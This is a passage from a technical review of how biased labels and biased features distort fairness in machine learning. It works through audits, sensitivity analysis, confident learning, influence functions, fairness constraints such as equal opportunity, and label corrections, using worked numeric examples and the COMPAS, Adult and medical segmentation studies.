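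The first row shows why one run isn't enough. Pombal and colleagues tested on the last two of eight months. If those months held a quarter of the applications, a group making up 1% of applicants would include only about a dozen frauds, and missing one more would lower its true positive rate by about 8 percentage points.

### A protocol for one dataset

Because each student has two labels, researchers could use the student records to test both sources of bias together. For example, they could measure how boys' error rates depend on biased labels and on poor measurement of study habits.

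1. Split the students at random into training, validation and test sets. Use exam results as the test labels throughout, and repeat the experiment with at least 20 splits.
2. Make a second version of the features by adding random noise to boys' study habits in all three sets.
3. Train the same algorithm on all four combinations of exam results or human predictions with original or noisier features.
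4. Choose each model's threshold once with validation labels of the same kind as its training labels, and once with exam results. In Stanley and colleagues' mammogram experiment, this choice changed the outcome greatly.
5. Record true and false positive rates for boys and girls separately, since a gap can stay the same while both groups do worse.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a column for sex, and again without the features that best predict sex.
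7. As a control, train on exam results with random errors added to both sexes' labels at the rates found in the human predictions for girls.
8. Repeat with a different type of algorithm and with half as many training students.

Suppose girls' true positive rate exceeds boys' by 4 points when the model is trained on the original features with exam results as labels, 9 with noisier features, 12 with human predictions as labels, and 24 with both flaws. The feature flaw alone adds 5 points and the label flaw alone adds 8, but together they add 20, so the interaction accounts for 7. If the gap in the control is 6 points, label errors that affect both sexes equally account for 2 of the label flaw's 8 points, and the other 6 come from how errors about boys differ from errors about girls. If the label effect grows when sex is included as a feature and shrinks when the proxies are removed, the model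 is applying what it learned from boys' wrong labels mainly to boys.

The original 4 points remain unexplained and could come from the existing features, real differences between boys and girls, chance or unfair exam results. The comparison between 5 and 8 also does not show which flaw matters more in schools, because the researchers chose the amount of noise, while the label errors came from real people.

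Flaws already in the data are a more serious problem when there is no second set of labels. If a fifth of B's positives are already mislabeled and researchers flip a fifth of the rest, 36% are wrong. The researchers believe they have raised the effective threshold from 0.50 to 0.63, but it has actually risen from 0.63 to 0.78. Their test labels also contain the original errors. Akpinar and colleagues therefore recommend synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the flaws in a real dataset. Lenders and Calders object that simulated data are unlikely to reflect the complexity of real people and the biases they face. Legast, Fouss and Calders compromise by injecting flaws into real datasets with little measured discrimination. This is sensible, although a dataset can also show little discrimination because two flaws offset each other.

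Random flips imitate human error poorly, because people tend to mislabel doubtful cases. Stanley and colleagues partly addressed this by changing labels only in the second-densest category of breast tissue, where a mistake is more plausible than in the densest. Jackson and colleagues criticise earlier work for flipping labels at random within groups, and their benchmark includes errors that depend on several features or on a record's age. But their main experiments flip labels at random among people of the same subgroup and class.

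Many of the results also come from the same few datasets. Chen and colleagues used Adult, and Ceccon and colleagues used Adult, COMPAS and German credit, among others. Pombal and colleagues' fraud experiments add a large and more recent dataset, but only the experiment on blocked applications compared real groups (older and younger applicants), while the others used artificial groups. Legast and colleagues found that characteristics of a dataset other than its type of bias also affect how well fairness methods work, so even a carefully isolated effect needs testing again on data from the model's intended setting.

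## Telling the sources apart without correct labels

The experiments in the previous section worked because the researchers had a second set of labels or had added the flaw themselves. Most organisations have only one dataset, and they usually can't tell what is wrong with it from the data alone.

### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose 28% of group B have a positive label. B's true base rate could be 28%, with all the labels correct, or 40%, with 30% of the positives recorded as negative (0.7 × 40% = 28%). We can't tell which by looking at the features. The table divides 1,000 members of B by the strength of their evidence, using the figures for positives and negatives from the earlier example.

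| Evidence | People | Positive labels | True positives if the labels are correct | True positives if 30% were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 260 | 140 | 140 | 200 |
| Moderate | 180 | 84 | 84 | 120 |
| Weak | 560 | 56 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 280 | 400 |

If 30% were flipped, 60 of the 600 true negatives have strong evidence, or 10%. If the labels are correct, 120 of the 720 true negatives do, or 17%. The same data therefore fit either label errors or a lower base rate combined with feature bias, meaning that the features separate B's positives from its negatives less well. A larger sample wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same share of positive labels for every kind of person.

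Other explanations fit too. Among people with strong evidence, 54% have a positive label. If label errors are unrelated to the features, the flip rate can't exceed 46%, because at that rate everyone with strong evidence would be truly positive. Any rate from zero to 46% is possible, so B's true base rate could be anywhere from 28% to 52%. Choosing one figure requires an assumption, for example that some people's features make them certain to be positive.

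Whether the labels are correct affects which people the model should accept. With a threshold of one half, a model trained on these labels rejects the 180 people with moderate evidence, because only 47% of them have a positive label. If 30% of positives were mislabeled as negative, these people's true chance of being positive is 67%, and the model should accept them. Lowering B's threshold to 0.35 would make it do so. But if the labels are correct, the same change would add more false positives (96) than true positives (84).

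In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues conclude more generally that one can construct opposing causal models that fit any dataset equally well, and that a metric or remedy that is right under one may be wrong under the other. Anyone who uses a metric or remedy therefore assumes a causal model, whether or not they say so. Equal opportunity treats the recorded labels as correct, which suits data whose group differences are legitimate and will persist when the model is used. Demographic parity suits data in which an unfair process produced the differences. Ordinary training also treats the labels as correct, so a developer who applies no remedy has still made an assumption.

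Some assumptions can still be more plausible than others. Someone who knows how a hospital orders tests, or where the police patrol, may have good reason to favour one cause, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset.

### Audits that use flawed labels

An audit normally compares a model's predictions with held-out labels from the same source as the training labels. Suppose B's true base rate is 40% and 30% of its positives have the wrong label. The table shows how two models would perform.

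| Model | Apparent true positive rate | Apparent false positive rate | Real true positive rate | Real false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about everyone | 100% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Reproduces the recorded labels | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The perfect model identifies all 400 positives, but the records list 120 of them as negative, out of 720 recorded negatives. An auditor comparing B with a correctly labeled group would conclude that the perfect model violates equalized odds and that the flawed model satisfies it, as in the earlier loan example.

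Medical *segmentation*, in which software outlines an organ or tumour on a scan, provides real examples. Experts' outlines are expensive, so many datasets include outlines drawn by other software. Researchers often evaluate a model with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used a breast MRI collection in which every scan had both kinds of outline. Their model's Dice score against the experts' outlines was 0.040 lower for patients aged 40 or under than for the oldest group. The same model's gap against the automated outlines was 0.056, or 40% larger.

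Automated labels can also make a gap between groups smaller but easier to detect. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae and discs on 76 scans. The average Dice score was 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against outlines from a second model trained on some of the same expert data. None of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference between groups with the experts' outlines, but 11 did with the automated ones, all between age groups. Yet the largest difference between age groups' median scores was 0.6 points with the automated outlines, compared with 2.7 with the experts'. The two models made similar mistakes, so scores varied about a quarter as much within each age group, and a trivial gap became detectable. An auditor who reported only significance would wrongly suggest that the gap was larger with the automated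 outlines.

A third possibility is that an audit shows improvement while the model gets worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes an experiment that shrank the outlines on a growing share of women's photographs. As that share rose from 50% to 75%, the apparent gap between men and women fell from 11.4 points to 10.0. The real gap, measured against the original outlines, rose from 5.5 points to 17.0.

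### How much label error would overturn a finding?

An auditor who can't measure the label errors can still calculate how many errors would change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed such a *sensitivity analysis* for tools that predict reoffending. They call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists". The simplest version of the analysis assumes that they are the only people labeled incorrectly.

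Let TP, FN, FP and TN be the shares of a group that the records count as true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, and let h be the share who are hidden positives. The model may have classified all of the hidden positives correctly, or none of them. If h is no larger than FP or TN, the real rates must lie within these limits:

TP / (TP + FN + h) ≤ true positive rate ≤ (TP + h) / (TP + FN + h)

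(FP − h) / (FP + TN − h) ≤ false positive rate ≤ FP / (FP + TN − h)

Among the 1,000 members of B above, a model that accepts only those with strong evidence has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 17%, measured against the recorded labels. If 12% of the group are hidden positives, the real true positive rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and the real false positive rate from zero to 20%. If the errors are unrelated to the features, the real rates are 50% and 10%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing which people have the wrong label, even when their number is known.

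Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Critics replied that such gaps result from different reoffending rates. Fogliato and colleagues therefore supposed that the true rates were equal and that the records had missed additional white reoffenders, equal to 12% of all white defendants. Under most assumptions about the missed reoffenders' scores, the gaps in error rates would be larger than recorded. Some assumptions would close one gap, but none would close them all.

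Findings about calibration were fragile too. COMPAS passed a test of whether Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. Just 20 hidden white reoffenders would make it fail if they all scored 8 out of 10. If the number who could share a score were limited, it would take 30. In data from Pennsylvania, a tool that Fogliato and colleagues built appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. It would have passed the test if the records had missed 6.9% of white reoffenders and these were distributed in the way most favourable to passing.

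These results show how much error would matter, but they don't estimate the actual amount. They also assume that Black defendants' records are correct, an assumption the paper's supplement drops. For robbery and assault, the arrest rates from 16 states described earlier suggest that the additional hidden reoffenders may be Black.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends the approach to other metrics and to flaws such as selection bias. Under realistic errors, the limits for many metrics were too wide to be informative. Predictive parity was the most fragile metric, and demographic parity was the most robust. Auditors can therefore measure demographic parity more reliably than the other metrics when labels are doubtful, but this is not a reason to prefer it as a goal.

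### Confident learning

Other methods try to find the wrong labels themselves. One of the best known is *confident learning*, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe as a way to clean data before training. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts and predict each person's label with a model trained on the other parts, so that no prediction uses the person's own label.
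2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class among the people recorded as belonging to it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each person to the class whose threshold their predicted probability meets. If they meet both, choose the more probable class. If they meet neither, leave them out of the count.
4. Treat a person as a suspected error if the assigned class differs from the recorded one.
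5. Scale the counts to match the number of recorded labels in each class, which gives an estimate of the flip rates.

Suppose that in B, where the base rate is 40%, the features fully determine the true label and 30% of the positives were wrongly recorded as negative. An ideal model gives all 400 true positives a 0.7 chance of a positive label. The threshold for the positive class is also 0.7, so all 400 meet it, and the method correctly flags the 120 whose recorded label is negative. Northcutt and colleagues assume that label errors depend only on the true class, and prove that the method can then find every error even with imperfect predictions, as long as the inaccuracies don't move anyone's predicted probability across a threshold.

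Label-noise bias violates that assumption because the errors also depend on the group. Suppose we add an equally large group A with the same base rate and correct labels. Its positives all have a predicted probability of 1, which raises the shared threshold to 0.88. B's 120 mislabelled positives, at 0.7, now fall below the threshold, so the method misses all of them.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, address this problem by using a separate model and separate thresholds for each group. They tested the method on 10,000 simulated people, with 40% of the minority's positives mislabelled as negative and 20% of the majority's negatives mislabelled as positive. The features also predicted the true label differently in the two groups, so a shared model mostly learned the majority's pattern. Separate models found more of the label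 errors and flagged fewer correct labels as wrong, particularly in the minority. The method also did better than ordinary confident learning on hate speech data. However, it requires the sensitive attribute and leaves each model with less data to learn from.

Separate models don't solve the identification problem. In the table of 1,000 people, where the features leave real uncertainty, the thresholds are 0.43 for the positive class and 0.78 for the negative class. The method flags 216 negative labels among people with strong or moderate evidence and 56 positive labels among people with weak evidence. Of those 272 labels, 96 are wrong if 30% of positives were flipped, and none are wrong if the data are correct. The method receives the same data in both cases, so it flags the same people.

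### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's error on one test case would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. The influence score is

influence = −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

where each g lists how sensitive the error on that example is to each of the model's parameters, and H describes how the slope of the average training error changes as the parameters change. A positive score means that the training example makes the error on the test case worse. If an example makes many misclassified test cases worse, its label may be wrong.

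Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested this on handwritten fours and nines after relabelling 20% of the training nines as fours. A cut-off that caught almost 90% of the wrong labels flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. The method worked less well on chest X-rays, after they flipped 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs. The mislabelled images still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled images also had high scores. In one example, three of the ten most harmful training images were mislabelled. The X-ray network had 11 million parameters, so Jørgensen and colleagues calculated H only for its last layer, which may have made the scores less accurate.

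The method also requires knowing which test cases the model got wrong. The experimenters flipped only training labels. If an organisation's test labels are wrong in the same way as its training labels, the method may count a correct prediction as a mistake and then flag the correctly labelled training examples that led to it. The experiments also didn't compare demographic groups, so it is unclear how well influence scores would reveal errors concentrated in one group.

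### The separation difference

Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure, the *separation difference*, for a whole dataset instead of individual labels. They train a model on part of the data, score the rest, and average two differences. The first is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group. The second is the probability that an advantaged positive scores above a disadvantaged negative, minus the probability that a disadvantaged positive scores above an advantaged negative.

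Flipping more of the disadvantaged group's positive labels raised the measure in almost every dataset, though only slightly in COMPAS. Varying the group's share of the data or the strength of the proxies changed it little. The measure is therefore useful for monitoring a known dataset, since a sudden rise would be a reason to check new labels.

A single value is much harder to interpret. Suppose group A has a 40% base rate, correct labels and the evidence from the earlier example, and the model can identify the groups. With B's data from the table above, the separation difference is 0.18, whether or not B's labels are correct. If B instead has a true base rate of 20%, correct labels and the same quality of evidence as A, the separation difference is 0.16. A difference in base rates alone can therefore produce nearly the same value. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible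 to distinguish flawed data from real group differences, and they give no threshold for how much bias is too much.

### Errors in image outlines

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adapts confident learning to outlines by treating each pixel as a label. Its *label error rate* is the number of pixels on which the recorded outline and the model's confident predictions disagree, divided by the number of pixels that either places inside the object. Its *directional rate* has the same denominator, but the numerator is the number of pixels the outline seems to include wrongly minus the number it seems to omit wrongly. A negative rate suggests that annotators drew the outlines too small.

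The clearest test used 30,000 photographs of faces. The researchers had shrunk some of the women's outlines themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. The directional rate was −6.1%, which correctly indicated that the outlines were too small. When they shrank all of the women's outlines, the directional rate weakened to −2.9% and the groups' error rates moved closer together, because the model had learned to draw women's outlines too small and so disagreed with the labels less. A flaw can therefore be harder for the audit to detect when it is more widespread.

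The distance between the network's average internal representations of men and women also grew, from 7.5 to 19.0, as the share of altered outlines rose from zero to 100%. This agrees with the earlier finding that flipped labels cause a network to encode the group. But the distance was already 7.5 when no outlines had been altered, and an auditor with one dataset can measure only one distance and has no baseline to compare it to.

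Results were less clear on other data. For microscope images of cells, the researchers gave one group looser outlines that differed in only about 4% of pixels, and the error rate barely changed. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs with outlines from several annotators, the estimated error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers changed anything. The gap could reflect worse outlines, but lesions may also be harder to outline on darker skin, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

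### Evidence from outside the dataset

Expert relabelling can show which explanation is right if the experts are reliable. In the example with 1,000 people, 720 have a negative label. If 30% of the positives were flipped, 120 of these labels are wrong, so experts who recheck a random 100 of the 720 should find about 17 errors. They should find none if the labels are correct. A hundred checks are enough to choose between the two explanations, but not to measure the error rate precisely. Finding 17 errors would be consistent with an error rate of roughly 11% to 26% among the negative labels, which corresponds to a true base rate of about 36% to 47%.

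The sample should cover both groups and both classes, and it should be random, because rechecking only the labels an algorithm flags would miss the errors it doesn't detect. The experts shouldn't know the recorded label. Even then, they may make the same systematic mistakes as the original annotators. Jones and colleagues recommend relabelling with one consistent diagnostic policy, which removes differences between policies but not mistakes in the policy used.

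The breast MRI study shows how a second set of labels can separate the sources. When Parikh and colleagues trained and tested on experts' outlines, the gap between younger and older patients was 0.040, so errors in the automated outlines can't explain it. Giving each age group the same number of easy and difficult cases left the gap at 0.036. Tumours in younger patients were 66% larger on average and varied more, which suggests that their scans are harder to outline. Training on the automated outlines and testing on the experts' outlines widened the gap to 0.066. Both sources therefore seem to contribute to the gap, unless the experts' own outlines are also worse for younger patients.

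Later outcomes are another kind of evidence. A biopsy can show whether a doctor's first diagnosis was right, and a bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. These loans would cost the bank money, but they would provide labels that don't depend on the loan officer's opinion. But an outcome doesn't help if the same flawed process records it, so waiting longer for rearrests won't reveal offences that the police never detect. For those, Fogliato and colleagues point to surveys in which people report their own offences. The surveys also contain errors, but they don't depend on an arrest.

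Researchers can check both features and labels against a second measurement, as they did when they compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples and cost-based health scores with blood tests. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to find and compare several possible target labels before choosing one. If the gap between groups changes greatly with the label, at least one of the labels is probably a poor measure of what the developer wants to predict.

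### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), moved the start date for these data requirements to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

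The amendments also broaden the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help providers who need the sensitive attribute to compare error rates or run confident learning separately for each group. But it doesn't give them correct labels, so a provider that examines only its own dataset may still be unable to tell feature bias from label-noise bias.

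## What fairness constraints and label corrections do under each source

A developer who suspects that training data are flawed can try to correct the labels or features, or can leave the data unchanged and add a *fairness constraint*, which restricts training to models that satisfy a criterion such as equal opportunity. How well either approach works depends on the kind of flaw, and often on facts that the dataset doesn't contain.

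### Which constraints still hold in use

A training algorithm can check a fairness constraint only against the recorded data, so a model may pass that check and still violate the constraint when it is used. Liao and Naghizadeh worked out when this happens by modeling a firm that sets a score threshold for each of two groups. The firm chooses the most profitable pair of thresholds that satisfies the constraint on flawed data, then applies them to people whose scores and labels are accurate.

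Suppose past decision makers randomly recorded some qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified. Demographic parity still holds because it doesn't use labels. Equal true positive rates also hold, because the members still recorded as qualified are a random sample of all the group's qualified members. If a firm accepts half of those recorded as qualified, it also accepts half of those who are truly qualified.

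The recorded negatives now include qualified people with high scores, so they are not a fair sample. In the example of 1,000 members of B, a model with a real false positive rate of 10% had a recorded rate of 17%. A firm that equalises the recorded rates is therefore too strict with B.

The table gives the results for other flaws. "Fails" means that the constraint generally fails, though it may hold by luck.

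| Flaw in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group: qualified people labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Advantaged group: unqualified people labelled qualified | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Disadvantaged group: scores of qualified people wrong | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Disadvantaged group: scores of unqualified people wrong | Fails | Holds | Fails |
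| Disadvantaged group: everyone's scores wrong | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Equalized odds requires both of the last two criteria, so it generally fails in every row.

The three rows on scores assume that the scores are wrong in the training data but right when the firm uses the model. If the scores are instead mismeasured in the same way in both settings and the labels are correct, then with enough data every constraint that holds in training also holds in use, because it was checked on the same kind of decisions the firm will make. For example, if a hospital trained a model under an equal opportunity constraint on readings from a skewed oximeter, the constraint would hold as long as the hospital kept that oximeter. It could fail if the hospital bought a more accurate one and didn't retrain the model.

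A constraint can have drawbacks even when it holds. Label flips in the disadvantaged group raise only that group's threshold when there is no constraint, but they raise both groups' thresholds under any of the three constraints in the table. The firm also loses profit under demographic parity or equal true positive rates. Liao and Naghizadeh see an advantage in this, because a firm that has to treat the groups alike has more reason to fix the disadvantaged group's data.

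### Tests on credit and income data

Liao and Naghizadeh tested the label results on FICO credit scores, treating the recorded repayment rates of Black and white borrowers as the truth and then understating those of Black borrowers. They assumed that a default costs the lender ten times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender requires at least a 91% (10/11) chance of repayment. A flip rate above 9% then excludes every Black applicant, because even someone certain to repay has a recorded chance below 91%. Without a fairness constraint, the lender excluded all Black applicants at fairly low flip rates, and every constraint tested prevented this.

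Demographic parity and equal true positive rates still held, as predicted. The gap in false positive rates grew from less than 0.01 with accurate data to about 0.04. Equalized odds seemed to hold too, but Liao and Naghizadeh attribute this to the dataset, in which requiring equal true positive rates largely determined the thresholds.

One experiment on the Adult and German credit data flipped a growing share of labels, trained models under each fairness constraint, and measured how much the models violated the constraint on the original labels. It then fitted a straight line to the violation against the share of labels flipped. A slope of 0.5 means that flipping another 10% of the labels adds about 5 percentage points to the violation.

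| Labels flipped | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high-earning women | −0.007 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Adult, low-earning men | 0.001 | 0.544 | 0.028 | 0.575 |
| German credit, good risks under 30 | −0.015 | 0.068 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| German credit, bad risks over 30 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.166 |

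The results mostly match the theory, except in the last row, where the flips should have broken equal true positive rates. Bad risks over 30 make up only 15% of that dataset, and the true positive rates were already 92% and 85%, so they had little room to rise.

The evidence on feature errors is thinner, because it comes only from simulated data. Liao and Naghizadeh simulated a flaw that understated the average score of qualified people in the disadvantaged group. Equal false positive rates still held, but demographic parity and equal true positive rates did not, as in the third row of the first table. Equal true positive rates were more sensitive to this flaw than demographic parity was, while the reverse was true for label errors. A developer who chooses a constraint for its robustness therefore has to guess which flaw the data has.

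### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

A model that rejects everyone satisfies all of these criteria, so satisfying one does not guarantee good decisions. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked when training on flawed data under a fairness constraint produces the model that is most accurate on the true labels.

Their answer is a theorem about equal opportunity. It assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong with the same probability η for every person, so the groups have equal base rates. Group A's data are accurate. In group B, which makes up a share r of the population, a random share of the positives and of the negatives may be missing, leaving shares b₊ and b₋. Some of B's remaining positives may also have the wrong label, with flip rate ν. Data are unlimited, and the model can tell the groups apart. Under an equal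 opportunity constraint, the model with the fewest recorded errors is then the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)b₊ − ηb₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₋ − η(1 − 2ν)b₊] > 0

If the first inequality fails, rejecting everyone produces fewer recorded errors than the best classifier does. If the second fails, accepting everyone does.

The conditions become much simpler when no records are missing. The second inequality then always holds, and the first reduces to

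rν < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η))

Without a constraint, the threshold formula gives the same limit for ν alone. The constraint therefore raises the maximum flip rate at which training still works by a factor of 1/r. If the best rule misclassifies 20% of people, unconstrained training fails once 37.5% of B's positives have the wrong label. Under the constraint, the limit is 75% if B is half of the population, and there is no limit if B is a quarter of it.

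The constraint works because the best rule satisfies it even on the flawed data, for the reason Liao and Naghizadeh give. Rejecting all of B may add little measured error on the recorded labels, but under the constraint a model that does so must also reject all of A, where the labels are correct and the errors are therefore counted.

In the example with three strengths of evidence, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members and a base rate of 40%, so the best rule accepts strong and moderate evidence in both.

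| Share of B's positives mislabelled | True positive rates in A and B, no constraint | True positive rates in A and B, equal opportunity | Real mistakes, no constraint | Real mistakes, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 400 | 400 |
| 30% | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 460 | 400 |
| 60% | 80%, 0% | 50%, 50% | 600 | 520 |
| 80% | 80%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 600 | 800 |

At 30%, the constraint recovers the best rule. At 60%, the model satisfies equal opportunity and makes fewer mistakes overall than without the constraint. But it is too strict with both groups, and A's true positive rate falls by 30 points even though A's labels are correct. At 80%, leaving out the constraint would have been better.

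This also explains why Liao and Naghizadeh found that thresholds always rise, while Blum and Stangl found that the best classifier can remain unchanged. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, scores vary continuously, so someone is always just above the threshold and any increase changes a decision. In Blum and Stangl's model, nobody is near the threshold, so it can move some distance without changing any decisions.

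In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) relax the unrealistic assumption that all people are equally predictable. The probability that the best rule is wrong may vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some limit below one half and the base rates stay equal. The same inequalities then guarantee recovery, with that limit in place of η. In the example, the best rule is wrong most often for people with moderate evidence, a third of the time. The formula therefore allows flip rates of up to 50%, exactly the rate at which the constrained model starts to reject people with moderate evidence.

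One result applies to data of any shape and concerns a model that may refer doubtful cases to a human. If the best such model satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, and the inequalities hold, the constrained model makes the same decisions on all of those cases. The guarantee doesn't cover the doubtful cases, where label errors cause most of their harm.

Other constraints do worse in Blum and Stangl's setting. With flipped labels, equalized odds rules out even a perfect classifier, as in the earlier audit example. It can succeed when B's positives are missing instead of mislabelled, the case Akpinar and colleagues simulated. Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, but their counterexample removes records from the data. When the only flaw is flipped labels, Sharma and Deshpande's exact conditions for demographic parity reduce to those for equal opportunity. This makes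 sense because flipping labels doesn't change how many people a rule accepts.

The assumption of equal base rates is the most restrictive. In the earlier example, the groups had base rates of 40% and 20%, and the best rule had true positive rates of 80% and 50%. An equal opportunity constraint would exclude that rule even if every label were correct. Blum and Stangl point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Here, evidence for equal base rates has to come from outside the dataset.

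### Harm to the group with correct labels

The theorem also requires that B's label errors all go in one direction, with positives recorded as negative. (Wang and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about errors that are uniform across groups, but in the theorem only B's positives have wrong labels.) If some of B's negatives are recorded as positive, B's recorded positives are no longer a representative sample of its qualified members, and an equal opportunity constraint can do harm.

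Wang and colleagues prove this for two groups that are identical except in their labels. A's labels are correct, while B's are flipped at the same rate in both directions. A model that doesn't know the group treats the two alike, so its real true positive rates are equal. But some of B's recorded positives are really negative, so B's recorded true positive rate is an average of the real true and false positive rates. It can match A's only if those two rates are equal, which would make the model no better than guessing.

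For example, suppose both groups have a base rate of 40%, and a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each. If 30% of B's positive labels and 30% of its negative labels are flipped, B has 460 recorded positives per 1,000 people, and the model accepts 260 of them, or 57%. An equal opportunity constraint applied to the recorded labels would rule this model out for a 23-point gap, even though its true positive rates are equal.

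To see whether this happens on real data, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult training data and left men's labels alone. The positive class seems to be low income, judging by the rates they report.

| Measured on correct labels | No constraint | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Men, accuracy | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Men, false positive rate | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Women, accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% |
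| Women, false positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% |

The constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 points to 1.8, but the resulting model classified 84% of high-earning men as low earners. This result is stronger evidence than the paper's small worked example. That example presents a model with 250 recorded errors as the best that satisfies the constraint, but accepting everyone also satisfies it, with 110 errors. A model trained on the pooled data without the constraint would also accept everyone, so the constraint didn't cause the harm there.

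Equalized odds can hurt the correctly labelled group even when the label errors all go in one direction. In the table above with 30% of B's positives mislabelled, accepting strong and moderate evidence gives a recorded false positive rate of 20% in A and 30% in B. The constrained model with the fewest recorded errors keeps this rule for B but makes A's decisions worse by accepting 60 more of A's 600 true negatives. The recorded rates then match, but the real false positive rates are 30% in A and 20% in B.

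### Reweighting

A developer who knows something about the label errors can try to undo them by *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Blum and Stangl analyse a simple version, which multiplies the weight of B's recorded positives until the ratio of positives to negatives is the same in B as in A. If both base rates are 40% and 30% of B's positives are recorded as negative, B has 280 recorded positives and 720 recorded negatives per 1,000 people, and the multiplier is 1.71. Of the 180 people in B with moderate evidence, 84 have a positive label. Reweighting raises their total weight to 144, against 96 for the negatives, so the model correctly accepts the whole category.

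Using the method requires knowing that the true base rates are equal, but not knowing the flip rate. If B's true base rate were 28% and its labels were correct, the same weights would lead the model to accept a category in which most people are negative.

Reweighting also fails if there is a second flaw. Blum and Stangl describe a group in which a quarter of the people are qualified, but half of the qualified people are labelled unqualified and two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining labels are positive, which matches the true proportion, so the multiplier is 1 and reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people have the wrong label. An equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier from data with both flaws if the inequalities hold.

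Jiang and Nachum proposed a more elaborate version of reweighting. According to *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023), they showed that training on their reweighted data is equivalent to training on the unobserved, unbiased labels. Blum and Stangl worry that, for reweighting generally, the right weights depend on the exact form of the bias.

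### Noise-adjusted losses

Another correction changes the *loss*, the penalty that training assigns to a mistake. Wang and colleagues adapt a formula from Natarajan and colleagues. Let a be the share of a group's positives recorded as negative, b the share of its negatives recorded as positive, and L₊ and L₋ the ordinary losses if the label were positive or negative. The adjusted losses are

recorded positive: [(1 − b)L₊ − aL₋] / (1 − a − b)

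recorded negative: [(1 − a)L₋ − bL₊] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1, a is 30%, and b is zero. The loss is then 1.43 for rejecting a recorded positive and −0.43, a reward, for accepting one. Accepting a recorded negative still has a loss of 1. A true positive is labeled correctly 70% of the time, so its average loss is 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 = 0 if accepted and 0.7 × 1.43 = 1 if rejected. Correct labels would have produced the same losses.

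This requires both flip rates for every group. A variant called *peer loss* penalises a model for agreeing with labels drawn at random from other members of the same group. If positives and negatives are equally common, it requires only the sum of each group's two flip rates. Otherwise, it also requires the base rate.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods after flipping between 10% and 55% of the labels in each class and group. They estimated the flip rates by confident learning within groups. All models had an equalized odds constraint. Each entry gives the largest gap in true or false positive rates, followed by accuracy, both measured on the original labels.

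| Dataset | Original labels | Flipped, no correction | Flipped, adjusted loss | Flipped, peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.5%, 83.8% | 8.4%, 76.1% | 1.4%, 76.0% | 1.7%, 75.1% |
| COMPAS, any arrest, four groups | 5.9%, 66.0% | 12.9%, 53.7% | 2.5%, 58.8% | 1.4%, 57.6% |
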